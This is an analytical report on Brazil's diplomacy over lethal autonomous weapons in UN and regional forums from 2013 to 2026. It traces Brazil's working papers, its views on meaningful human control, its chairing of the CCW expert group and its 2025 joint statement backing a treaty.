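# Brazil's position on lethal autonomous weapons in UN and regional forums

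## The weapons, the UN forums and how they decide

Brazil wants a treaty that keeps the use of force by autonomous weapons under human control. It wants states to negotiate the treaty within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts particular kinds of weapon, and has long asked for it to be a new protocol to that convention. In a working paper for the convention's annual meeting, Brazil (2025) again called for a legally binding instrument and described the draft then under discussion in Geneva as a sound basis for negotiations.

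### Autonomous weapons and the worry about them

An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention after someone has activated it. UN documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), and campaigners call them killer robots.

The same armed drone can be remotely piloted or autonomous, depending on how it is used. Suppose a soldier sends a small drone with an explosive charge against enemy supply trucks. If the soldier watches the video feed, recognises a truck and steers the drone into it, the drone is remotely piloted, because a person picked that truck at that moment, however much software is on board. If the soldier instead loads a description of military trucks, marks out ten kilometres of road, launches the drone and turns to other work, the drone is an autonomous weapon. It flies along the road until its software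 matches an object to the description, and then it dives. The soldier chose only a category of target and an area, and no person chose the specific object it hits.

States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General collected governments' views in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and they differed mostly over borderline cases. Several governments wanted to exclude certain automatic air and missile defences, because these are defensive, run on deterministic algorithms and have been used for decades without legal controversy. Some disliked the word "lethal", since whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it. Governments also disagreed about whether such a weapon must contain artificial intelligence. Several insisted that a weapon is still autonomous if human input is only nominal, as when a soldier presses a confirm button without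 really affecting the choice of target.

The main question in the talks is whether a person using a weapon that works like this can still apply the law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law) and answer for the result. Three of its rules matter most. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to check the target, take feasible steps to spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts change. The soldier with the truck-hunting drone cannot easily do any of this. By the time the drone dives, the truck may be carrying wounded men or standing next to a bus. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes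 this body of law, says more generally in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

The other concern is responsibility. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a history of the Geneva talks, states concluded in 2019 that governments, parties to conflicts and individuals remain responsible at all times for obeying the law. Few dispute this principle, but it is less clear what it achieves when the responsible person could not have foreseen the strike. At the UN General Assembly in 2025, Brazil argued that nobody can delegate accountability for life-and-death decisions "to algorithms".

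### Human control and the two-tier approach

Meaningful human control is the demand that people understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to judge it and answer for it. The phrase is vague on its own, but the governments that wrote to the Secretary-General specified some of what it involves. They said people should have sufficient information about the weapon and the setting, and be able to exercise the judgement that humanitarian law requires. People should also be able to limit the weapon's tasks and targets, and the duration, area and scale of its use, and to change its mission or switch it off.

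A soldier could meet much of that list with the same drone by restricting it to a short stretch of road that a scout has just observed, for ten minutes, and by keeping a working link to abort. A person's control therefore depends on the circumstances as well as on the machine. Since 2024 the Geneva draft has used the wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which means that the control required also varies with the circumstances of use.

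How far the two phrases overlap is debatable. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, recorded one delegation in January 2026 that wanted to prohibit systems allowing for neither kind of control. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by a coalition of campaign groups, warns that the talks' growing focus on legal compliance could push meaningful human control into the background. The difference matters because a machine that obeyed the law reliably enough might need very little human control if control is only a means of compliance, but better accuracy does not answer the objection that leaving a decision to kill to a machine is wrong in itself. Some governments told the Secretary-General that a focus on meaningful human control was not useful and that no single standard could fit every weapon.

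Most proposals for rules take a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The difficulty is deciding which to prohibit. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly, and would restrict the others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. In 2022 Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, proposed prohibiting systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and all systems that target people. The Geneva draft also has two tiers, but states there have not taken up the question of weapons that target people, as Stop Killer Robots complains. A government can therefore support the two-tier approach without specifying most of what it would ban.

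### A protocol or voluntary guidelines

A protocol to the CCW is a treaty, so it legally binds the states that join it. Voluntary guidelines, codes of conduct and political declarations may shape how armies train and what companies build, but they are not legally binding, and a government that drops them faces embarrassment at most.

According to Digital Watch, the Geneva talks were considering four options by 2020: a binding treaty, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, and no new legal measures. The argument for the last option is that humanitarian law already covers every weapon and is clear enough. The ICRC agrees that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but denies that it gives all the answers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, Russia and the United States rejected a binding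 agreement in 2021 and argued for a "code of conduct" instead.

Diplomats have since avoided resolving this split by using the word "instrument", which can mean a treaty or a set of guidelines. In 2023 the CCW's parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A government's call for an instrument is therefore clearly a call for a treaty only if it includes the words "legally binding".

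### The CCW and the consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the convention itself and restrictions on weapons in separate protocols. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

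Parties to the convention do not have to accept every protocol. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties to the convention in March 2025, including Brazil, but 111 to the protocol on blinding lasers and 99 to the one on explosive remnants of war. A sixth protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it. Supporters of a treaty often cite the laser protocol because states adopted it in 1995, before any army had used the weapon. That precedent is now weaker, since the ICRC itself describes autonomous weapons as already in use and spreading.

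The convention's parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Since 2017 they have worked through a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group, or GGE). The group is open to all parties and in practice consists of diplomats and their advisers. It adopted eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019 and began drafting under the 2023 mandate. From 2024 to 2026 its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" of possible elements.

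All this work runs by consensus, so states adopt a decision only if no party objects. The group's mandate required it to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). A state can therefore block a text even if it would never have to sign it. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing a majority at the CCW's 2021 review conference from opening negotiations on binding rules.

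States can also object over procedure rather than weapons. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the other states restricted observers' participation. The parties met informally instead (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). A year later, Brazil regretted that procedural impasses had prevented substantive discussion at the annual meeting for the third year running.

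The consensus rule comes more from practice than from the treaty's wording. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, a conference must meet to negotiate it. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 parties and recommends this route if consensus fails. However, Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, pointed out that although Article 8 never uses the word "consensus" for the adoption of protocols, it requires states to adopt them "in the same manner as this Convention". If participants read that phrase as an indirect reference to consensus, a majority could open the conference, but a single state could still block the protocol's adoption.

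### The General Assembly and regional conferences

The UN General Assembly in New York includes every UN member, whether or not it has joined the CCW. It decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. Resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, and even states that vote for them are not legally bound to follow them.

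General Assembly resolutions can still lead to further work. Resolution 78/241 led to the Secretary-General's 2024 report, and Resolution 79/62 led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended, according to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign values the Assembly because states can discuss ethics and human rights there, in a forum it describes as safe from "abuse of consensus". Human Rights Watch (2022) proposed moving from the CCW to a separate treaty process in which states would decide both procedure and substance by majority vote. A group of willing states could finish such a treaty faster, though the main military powers would probably not join, at least at first.

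Regional conferences have less formal power than either UN forum. In the 2023 Belén Communiqué, Latin American and Caribbean governments declared a common aim, but such a text creates no obligations and cannot give negotiators in Geneva a mandate.

### The camps in 2026

A clear majority of states that have taken a position want binding rules, but published counts differ because they measure different things. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that had at some point supported a legally binding instrument. At the midpoint of the CCW review conference in November, the group's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98, and *Países vão negociar regulamentação de robôs assassinos até 2028*, by the Reuters reporter Farge (2026), put the number at about 100.

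Fewer states had said they were ready to start negotiating. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the number at 76 in September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the 128 parties, and more than Article 8 would require, but they decide by consensus, so a majority is not enough to start negotiations.

Farge names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, but they did not block the expert group's final report. The group adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. The report affirms the need for human control and judgement, but Human Rights Watch found that Russia and the United States, among others, had insisted on cuts. The text no longer refers to ethics, predictability or the design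 of weapons, and it now covers only humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole.

The November conference ended in a similar compromise. Its Swiss president, Julien Thoni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

### What papers, conduct and votes can reveal

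Brazil's own papers are the best guide to what it wants. Its diplomats choose the words, so a change from "instrument" to "legally binding instrument", or from one description of human control to another, is probably deliberate. But a paper commits a government to little. A government can ask for a strong treaty knowing that others will block it, and it rarely writes down what it would give up.

A delegation's conduct in negotiations is better evidence of its priorities, because it has to put in effort, find partners and decide which compromises to accept. But much of the bargaining happens in private, and when all 128 parties adopt a decision by consensus, the formal record does not distinguish Brazil, which wanted a stronger decision, from Russia, which wanted a weaker one.

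General Assembly votes show differences between states publicly, year after year, but they are an imprecise measure of a state's position. A government votes on a whole text and may dislike half of it, and it gives up little by voting for a text that binds nobody. An explanation of vote, in which a state gives its reasons and its reading of the text, can change how the vote should be understood. In 2023 Brazil abstained on a resolution about the treaty that bans cluster munitions. Brazil (2023) explained that it had supported a binding CCW protocol to phase out cluster munitions and had stayed away from the Oslo Process, the separate negotiations that produced the ban. Without that explanation, the abstention looks like indifference to the weapon.

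## What Brazil's proposals say about human control and a treaty

### The first call for binding rules

Brazil raised concerns about autonomous weapons for several years before it asked for a treaty. At the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, it mentioned "the trivialization of war" and uncertainty over who would answer for killings, according to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries' positions. In April 2017, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) was still urging Brazil's foreign minister to join the 19 states that wanted a ban. The campaign's letter also asked Brazil to pay its CCW dues. Brazil had last paid in 2010 and owed $238,906, or 42% of the parties' total arrears. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018) recounts that the expert group's August session was cancelled because of unpaid dues, and that Brazil's payment later in the year enabled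 the group to meet in November.

Brazil first called for a new legally binding instrument at that November 2017 meeting, where it told the group there was "enough critical mass now" to develop one. Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, counted this as support for a ban, but it is not clear that Brazil wanted to ban every autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch quotes it as objecting to "certain" systems with autonomous capabilities, so it may have considered others lawful. However, *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017) listed Brazil among the states that thought autonomous weapons could not comply with humanitarian law. In its later papers, Brazil settled on prohibiting some of these weapons and regulating the others.

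According to Acheson, the Netherlands argued that human control over the "wider loop", the decisions that surround a weapon's use, was enough. Brazil answered that the wider loop helps to establish who is responsible, but that control has to refer to the "inner loop", the weapon's own operation, if states want to know which weapons are compatible with the law. At the same meeting, Brazil wanted a treaty but did not entirely reject a political declaration, provided it helped states agree on a definition and affirm that humanitarian law applies.

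### The 2018 proposal and the Rio Seminar

In August 2018 Brazil, Austria and Chile proposed a mandate for treaty negotiations in the CCW. As Stop Killer Robots reported, the treaty's purpose would be "to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions" of weapons, which are selecting and engaging targets. Brazil later described the proposal as a binding "positive obligation" to ensure human control, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban*. Unlike a prohibition, a positive obligation requires a state to do something. A state would therefore breach the duty by using a weapon without enough control, even if the treaty did not list that type of weapon. This approach suits a fast-changing technology, but its effect depends almost entirely on what counts as control.

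Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 11* recorded that a vast majority favoured opening negotiations in 2019, but the meeting ended on 1 September without agreement on how to proceed.

On 20 February 2020, Brazil held the Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems at the Naval War College in Rio de Janeiro. It was one of the first multilateral meetings on the subject that a government had organised outside the UN. Officials from the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany and Austria took part, along with the ICRC, campaigners, academics, the Brazilian navy and the Brazilian defence industry's association. One panel debated whether a new protocol was needed, with speakers from Russia's foreign ministry and Harvard Law School on opposite sides.

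FUNAG, a foundation linked to Brazil's foreign ministry, published the proceedings as *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They include the two working papers that Brazil submitted to the expert group that August. The papers are the fullest statement of what Brazil wants.

### The 2020 roadmap

Brazil submitted *Operationalizing the Guiding Principles: a roadmap for the GGE on LAWS* on 6 August 2020, after the group's chair had asked how states could put their eleven guiding principles into practice. It proposed a "bottom-up" approach, in which officials, lawyers, engineers and soldiers would first build agreement on particular problems. The "ultimate goal" was a new protocol to the CCW. There were four paths towards it:

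1. States would share their national rules on autonomous weapons, such as directives, rules of engagement, chains of command and requirements for design and purchase. They would also help one another with training and with legal reviews of new weapons, which Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires.
2. A network of legal experts, with the UN's disarmament research institute as its hub, would establish which law applies and identify possible gaps. Its report could go to the next CCW review conference.
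3. Governments, companies, scientists and military experts would hold conferences on standards for artificial intelligence. They would discuss certification, benchmarks for engineers, corporate codes of conduct and government procurement.
4. Contact officials in foreign and science ministries would exchange doctrines and discuss verification and proliferation, including to terrorists. Regional defence meetings would take up the subject and issue political declarations.

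The protocol could then contain a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, along with specific obligations for the critical functions. It could also prohibit the production and use of "certain categories of AI weapons" and set up verification and enforcement. Its parties would meet to review how it was working and update it.

States could take all four paths in Brazil's roadmap without ever agreeing to a treaty, and Brazil set no deadline for moving from one stage to the next. It described negotiations as an "outcome" of the paths, which a government seeking delay could read as requiring the preparatory work to come first. This room for delay fits badly with Brazil's warning, in the same document, that the speed of weaponisation "does not allow for the luxury of long years hesitating".

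### Is a treaty premature?

Brazil gave two reasons for not waiting until the technology matures. First, autonomous weapons will keep evolving during negotiations, so there is no finished technology to wait for. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, were fully operational when states regulated them. Second, the effects of delay may be irreversible. Brazil argued that once the technology crosses certain thresholds, developments on the ground will make negotiations irrelevant.

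Russia and the United States disagreed, calling a new treaty "premature" in August 2019. In 2017, Britain had thought it too early to ban the weapons because no one had defined them, while Israel had thought it too early to define them. Acheson called this a catch-22. The objection reflects a reasonable worry that a treaty describing today's machines might miss future ones or restrict harmless ones. Brazil answered that the main obligation would concern human control, which does not depend on a particular technology, and that review meetings could amend the details.

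Events have also weakened the objection. In 2017 Israel still referred to the weapons' "futuristic nature". By August 2026 the ICRC regarded it as settled that armed forces would use autonomous weapons, and thought the question was how to regulate them (ICRC, 2026).

Brazil's claim about irreversibility is less convincing, because its own examples show that states can restrict weapons that armies already have. Delay makes agreement harder, since an army that has bought a weapon and trained with it has more to give up. That is a good reason to start early, but it does not mean a late treaty would be useless.

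### Is existing law enough?

The other objection is that existing law is already a "sufficiently clear regulatory framework", to use a phrase from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Those who hold this view can argue that a commander who launches a weapon knowing it is unpredictable has accepted the risk and must answer for the result. They can also argue that Article 36 reviews should keep unlawful weapons out of service.

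In 2017, Brazil supported more standardised reviews but did not think they removed the need for a multilateral instrument. In the roadmap, it went further and called existing rules insufficient to ensure "fully responsible use" of autonomous weapons. It did not fully demonstrate this, since under the second path lawyers were still supposed to find out whether the rules had gaps.

Austria (2025) later argued more directly that humanitarian law "was designed for humans" and that applying it to algorithms without clear guidance leaves legal uncertainties. The law seems to lack detail more than coverage. It requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but it does not specify how long a weapon may search for targets unsupervised, or whether its crew must be able to call off an attack.

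Some governments that had resisted a treaty now accept that more detailed rules would help. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles from ten states, including the United States, Britain and Japan, with prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of" humanitarian law. The dispute is therefore now largely about whether detailed rules should be binding and whether they should go beyond existing law.

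### Brazil's definitions, applied to an anti-radar weapon

Brazil's second paper, *LAWS and human control: Brazilian proposals for working definitions*, followed on 19 August 2020. Brazil warned that searching for the perfect technical definition could hold up the talks, a danger it called a "conceptual trap". It recommended a short definition from the ICRC and SIPRI, which covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and attack targets without human intervention". It also offered a longer definition of an "intelligent weapon system" that recognises patterns in combat and is capable "of learning to operate and make decisions" about its targets.

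The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. The crew has loaded the signal profile of an enemy air-defence radar and set a 400-square-kilometre search area and a two-hour flight time. When a radar in that area emits a matching signal, the munition dives at it. Nobody has picked that particular radar, and the software does not change during the flight.

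The anti-radar munition is an autonomous weapon under the short definition, but probably not under the longer one, because it compares signals with a stored profile and learns nothing. Brazil presented the longer wording as an "addition" and did not explain how the two fit together, so a government that wanted to exempt its existing munitions would have an incentive to prefer the longer one. Brazil also worried that intelligent machines would reprogram themselves and bypass human instructions, which this munition cannot do. But another of its concerns does apply, which is that after a "fire and forget" launch, the operator may not be sure of the final target, or of the time and place of the attack.

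Brazil made human control the "cornerstone" of its proposal, under which people must retain the ability to "supervise, intervene and deactivate attack procedures". For example, if a radar-seeking munition sends video back to its crew and the enemy has parked the radar beside a clinic, a supervisor can see the clinic and abort the attack. If the crew has no link, or the enemy jams it, the munition will dive at the radar anyway, because the radar signal contains no information about the clinic.

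Brazil distinguished human control from human judgement. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" and argued in 2017 that no fixed level of control could suit every weapon. A commander who had studied the area, expected no civilians there and chosen a narrow signal profile might meet the American standard even without a link to the munition. Brazil thought this insufficient. It described judgement as subjective and concerned with doctrine, training and the decision to deploy a weapon, whereas control concerns the weapon's operation and is objective, because one can check whether the weapon is in off, stand-by, manual, semi-automatic or automatic mode.

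A mode setting may show that a person was able to intervene, but not that they had the time or information to do so sensibly. A supervisor with forty munitions in the air and five seconds to assess each attack has formal control but very little in practice. Deciding whether control is meaningful requires some of the judgement that Brazil wanted to set aside.

Brazil suggested that a weapon should require its supervisor's password before switching from semi-automatic to fully autonomous mode. For the anti-radar munition, this would record who let it attack alone, but it would not help that person foresee the radar moving next to a clinic an hour later. Holding that person accountable is fair only if other rules keep the weapon's behaviour reasonably foreseeable, for example by limiting its search area and flight time.

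Finally, Brazil would allow more autonomy in defence than in attack. A person has no time to approve each step when a missile is incoming, so "greater flexibility may be granted". Brazil would require more human control in offensive operations, especially in populated areas. It did not say how to classify a weapon like the anti-radar munition, which might attack a radar that guides missiles towards the crew's own city. But Brazil based the exception on lack of time, so a munition that circles for two hours would rarely qualify.

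### Defence, technology and humanitarian aims

Ambassador Alessandro Candeas, who directed the foreign ministry's defence department, wrote in the introduction to the FUNAG volume that Brazil wanted a protocol that balanced "defense and security needs and technological progress" with humanitarian purposes. The definitions paper suggests what that balance might look like. Missile defences could remain highly autonomous, and armies could use autonomous weapons in attacks under supervision, while a smaller group of weapons would be illegal. Brazil wanted to choose that group based on "ethical and moral considerations", but neither paper names any weapon that would be in it.

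Brazil also wanted a treaty that did not create "asymmetries among 'haves' and 'have nots'", an understandable concern for a country that has a defence industry but not the military budgets of the leading powers. A protocol could still create a different asymmetry if the best-armed states did not join it.

Brazil offered the reassurance that the law of war "does not hamper strategic competition and technological development". That understates the military disadvantage. If a protocol required a working link to every anti-radar munition, an army whose enemy was good at jamming would have to give up some attacks. Brazil argued more convincingly in the same paragraph that stronger humanitarian law serves collective security. On that view, the rules are worth having despite the disadvantage.

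### From the 2021 paper to an engineering standard

In June 2021 Brazil, Chile and Mexico submitted elements for a "future normative framework conducive to a legally binding instrument". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) cites the paper as an example of that month's treaty proposals, which it describes as stronger and more specific than those of September 2020. Brazil also spoke for the three countries in the expert group on 24 September, according to the clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021). Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes joint contributions that Brazil submitted with Austria, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand.

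Chile and Mexico's *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022) builds on the three-country paper that they and Brazil had formally introduced on 5 August 2021. Brazil more likely stayed out of the 2022 paper because it was chairing the expert group that year than because its position had changed.

The next papers Brazil submitted on its own were more technical. In 2024 and again in 2025, it proposed using a standard from the IEEE, an international association of engineers, as "a building block for confidence building measures". These measures are steps states take to reassure one another, such as exchanging information, usually without a binding obligation. The standard is an ontology for ethically driven robotics, a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them so that people and software use terms in the same way.

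Governments could use such a vocabulary to describe who may activate the anti-radar munition, what it does on its own and how its crew can stop it. Other governments could then compare it with their own weapons. The vocabulary continues the roadmap's work on engineering benchmarks and transparency, and it might make a treaty easier to apply. It would not settle how much control is enough, and states that oppose a treaty could adopt it without accepting one. The IEEE papers are therefore compatible with Brazil's aim of a treaty but are weak evidence for it.

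### Two formulas for human control

In New York in October 2025, Brazil told other governments that the use of force "must always be subject to meaningful human control and oversight". The following month, Brazil's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW meeting in Geneva praised the draft text for developing "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil helped draft, also welcomed growing convergence around that phrase.

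The most striking difference is the word "judgement", which Brazil firmly rejected as a standard in 2020. If the Geneva formula requires both judgement and control in every case, it largely meets Brazil's old objection. The crew of the anti-radar munition would have to plan the attack carefully and also keep some control over the weapon in flight. If states may instead choose the mix that suits the context, a government could argue that careful planning made a link to the weapon unnecessary. This is close to the American position that Brazil opposed.

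"Context-appropriate" is less of a concession, because Brazil had argued for different levels of control in defence and attack. In New York Brazil stated human control as a principle that always applies, but in Geneva it gave the formula a narrower purpose, describing it as an element "towards ensuring compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law).

So the difference could matter a great deal in a treaty. It is less significant as evidence that Brazil has changed its mind, since in the same New York statement Brazil endorsed the Geneva draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations. Most plausibly, Brazil prefers the stronger formula and will accept the other one to get negotiations started. It would then have to make considerable improvements to the text during those negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected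 in January that the draft gave less weight to measures for preventing harm throughout a weapon's life cycle than to its other provisions. Brazil had argued in 2020 for setting limits early in that cycle.

Brazil's description of the treaty also became less specific. In 2020 it proposed "a new Protocol to the CCW". In the November 2025 paper it asked for a legally binding instrument and for negotiations within the CCW, but did not call the instrument a protocol. In New York it spoke only of "an instrument". This does not amount to a retreat, because a treaty negotiated within the CCW would normally be a protocol and Brazil restored the words "legally binding" within weeks.

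### Regulation in Brazil

The roadmap began with national rules, on the theory that domestic progress would build confidence for a treaty. Brazil had a chance to do this after it re-established its National Commission for the Dissemination and Implementation of International Humanitarian Law (CNDIH), an advisory body that the government had abolished in 2019. CNDIH's *Ata da Iª Reunião da Comissão Nacional* (2024), the minutes of its first meeting that April, lists autonomous weapons first in the work plan. The minutes mention a need to regulate the sector in Brazil and to adapt internal rules to an increasingly common technology. Nobody objected, and the defence ministry's representative explicitly agreed to the plan.

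Brazil then told other governments about the plan on the *Implementation of IHL* pages of the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's website. It listed the weapons' "need of regulation in Brazil" in the commission's programme for 2024–2025. The entry is marked as not completed.

Little seems to have come of it. CNDIH's *Relatório de Atividades* (2024) reduces the task to "debating" the subject, and its passage on autonomous weapons describes only Brazil's diplomacy abroad, with no mention of draft rules or a subcommittee. The commission did more on its other two priorities. It set up a subcommittee on cultural property, which met in September 2024, and lobbied Congress for a bill to protect the Red Cross emblem. The report's suggestions for 2025 include both of these subjects but cover autonomous weapons only through a general reference to the priorities already agreed.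 The commission appears to have published no activity report since. The armed forces may have internal rules, but Brazil has not shared any, although it asked states in its roadmap to share such examples.

The 2024 report also describes a gap in Brazilian law that affects accountability for the use of any weapon. Brazil's higher courts have ruled that prosecutors cannot charge someone with a crime that only a treaty defines. According to the report, prosecutors would therefore need a Brazilian statute that defines the offences and sets the penalties before they could prosecute violations of the Fourth Geneva Convention or the crimes in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court.

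## How Brazil has acted in the Geneva negotiations, 2022 to 2026

### Brazil as chair

Brazil chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023. A chair drafts the texts that states negotiate, but must seek wording that every party can accept, including those that want no treaty. The parties designated Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico on 11 February 2022 through a silence procedure, under which a choice stands unless someone objects in writing. Russia and the United States were therefore at least willing to work under a chair whose government wanted binding rules.

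The GGE on LAWS met only informally from 9 to 11 March 2022 and did not adopt its agenda until 25 July, according to its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). Damico held six days of informal meetings in between. On 29 July, states adopted conclusions that listed five options without choosing one. Four, ranging from a binding treaty to no new legal measures, were close to those discussed in 2020. The fifth was a set of prohibitions and regulations based on humanitarian law. States also agreed that each is responsible for its wrongful acts with these weapons and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must obey humanitarian law, but the conclusions do not mention human control.

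The 2021 review conference had told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group recommended that in 2023 it "intensify the consideration of proposals" and elaborate the same possible measures. Barbosa and Macedo (2022), in *Um novo momento para a discussão de Sistemas de Armas Autônomas*, saw little progress in the group's report but thought the quality of the discussions had improved significantly.

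The group agreed on more in May 2023. States concluded in their report that nobody may deploy an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with international law. For other autonomous weapons, they said governments should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and should train operators. The report combined prohibitions and regulations, an approach that had been only one of the five options a year earlier. States could probably agree to this because they no longer had to support a treaty to support the combination. That March, the United States, Britain and several allies had proposed draft articles with prohibitions and regulations, all based on existing humanitarian law.

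The need for consensus again limited the outcome. The prohibition covered only weapons that were already unlawful, and the words "when necessary" left each government to decide whether its weapons needed limits. The group did not settle how much human control a weapon requires or recommend negotiating a treaty. These omissions reflect what all the parties could accept, so they are weak evidence of what Brazil wanted.

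### The 2022 proposals without Brazil's name

Other states asked for much more during Brazil's first year as chair. The *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which had ten sponsors including Argentina, proposed that the group recommend a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. Argentina and ten other states also submitted a complete draft of a Protocol VI. Brazil sponsored neither paper, although it had been asking for a protocol.

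Brazil is unlikely to have stayed away because it disliked the roadmap's content. The sponsors described human control as a combination of judgement and intervention, and defined intervention as the ability to supervise a weapon and to deactivate it or abort an attack. Brazil defined control in very similar terms in 2020. It might have objected to counting judgement as part of control, but it accepted a formula containing both words three years later.

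Brazil's name is on none of the ten working papers that the GGE on LAWS listed for 2022, not even the one by Chile and Mexico, its partners the year before. This is probably because Brazil was chairing the group and a chair is expected to be neutral, though Brazil does not seem to have given a reason publicly. It began submitting papers again in 2024, after the Netherlands took over the chair. The Netherlands then showed similar restraint: it had co-sponsored a European paper in 2022, but in 2025 it did not join a large group of states, including Belgium, France and Germany, that endorsed its own ambassador's draft.

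Neutrality of this kind is a custom that states apply loosely. In September 2026, Switzerland openly called for a legally binding instrument while its ambassador was preparing to preside over the review conference. Brazil could probably have supported the draft protocol as a country while Damico remained impartial as chair. It seems to have chosen to be more cautious, perhaps because Russia had shown how easily a party could hold up a meeting.

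### The joint statement of September 2025

Brazil did much more to organise support for a treaty after it left the chair. It drafted a statement with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland and delivered it at the expert group's September 2025 session on behalf of 39 parties, including itself. The observers Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand also associated themselves with the statement.

In the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*, these countries called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations", even though it was unfinished. They expected to resolve their remaining differences by the end of the group's mandate in 2026, and said states "can and should" deal with any that remained in the subsequent negotiations.

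Under this bargain, states that wanted stricter rules would stop holding out for a better draft, in the hope of starting negotiations sooner. This suited a diverse coalition because its members did not yet have to agree on the final rules. The signatories also asked only for "an instrument", without specifying that it had to be legally binding. That omission probably made it easier for some governments to sign, but it also means that a state's signature does not show that it is committed to a treaty.

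Brazil could not present the statement at the annual meeting of the CCW's parties that November because delegates skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. Brazil and its partners instead had it issued as a working paper on behalf of 42 parties and two observers (Brazil and others, 2025). Belgium was now among the five countries presenting it. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa were no longer on the list.

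The signatories included France, Germany, Italy, Pakistan and Sweden, as well as small states such as Nauru and Lesotho. Stop Killer Robots found it encouraging that the list included both states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and countries that the weapons could harm most. Russia, the United States, China, India, Israel and Britain did not sign, nor did Argentina and the Philippines, which had sponsored the draft protocol in 2022.

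By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from the 42 that had signed Brazil's statement nine months earlier. Brazil can take only part of the credit, since campaigners, the ICRC and other governments were pressing for the same thing. But the statement is better evidence of Brazil's priorities than a paper it wrote alone, because drafting it, finding signatories in every region and presenting it took sustained work.

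### What the expert group adopted in September 2026

The bargain was weak because states opposed to a treaty had not agreed to it and could keep removing parts of the draft without promising to negotiate afterwards.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, records states' provisional consensus on several passages, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any party could therefore reopen any passage until the last day. Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants in the January consultations had already noticed that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing.

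The final session opened on 31 August. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the opening, records the chair reminding delegates that they had only 30 more hours in the room. Russia accepted the rules of procedure but said it would regard its agreement as void if non-governmental participants made accusations against states.

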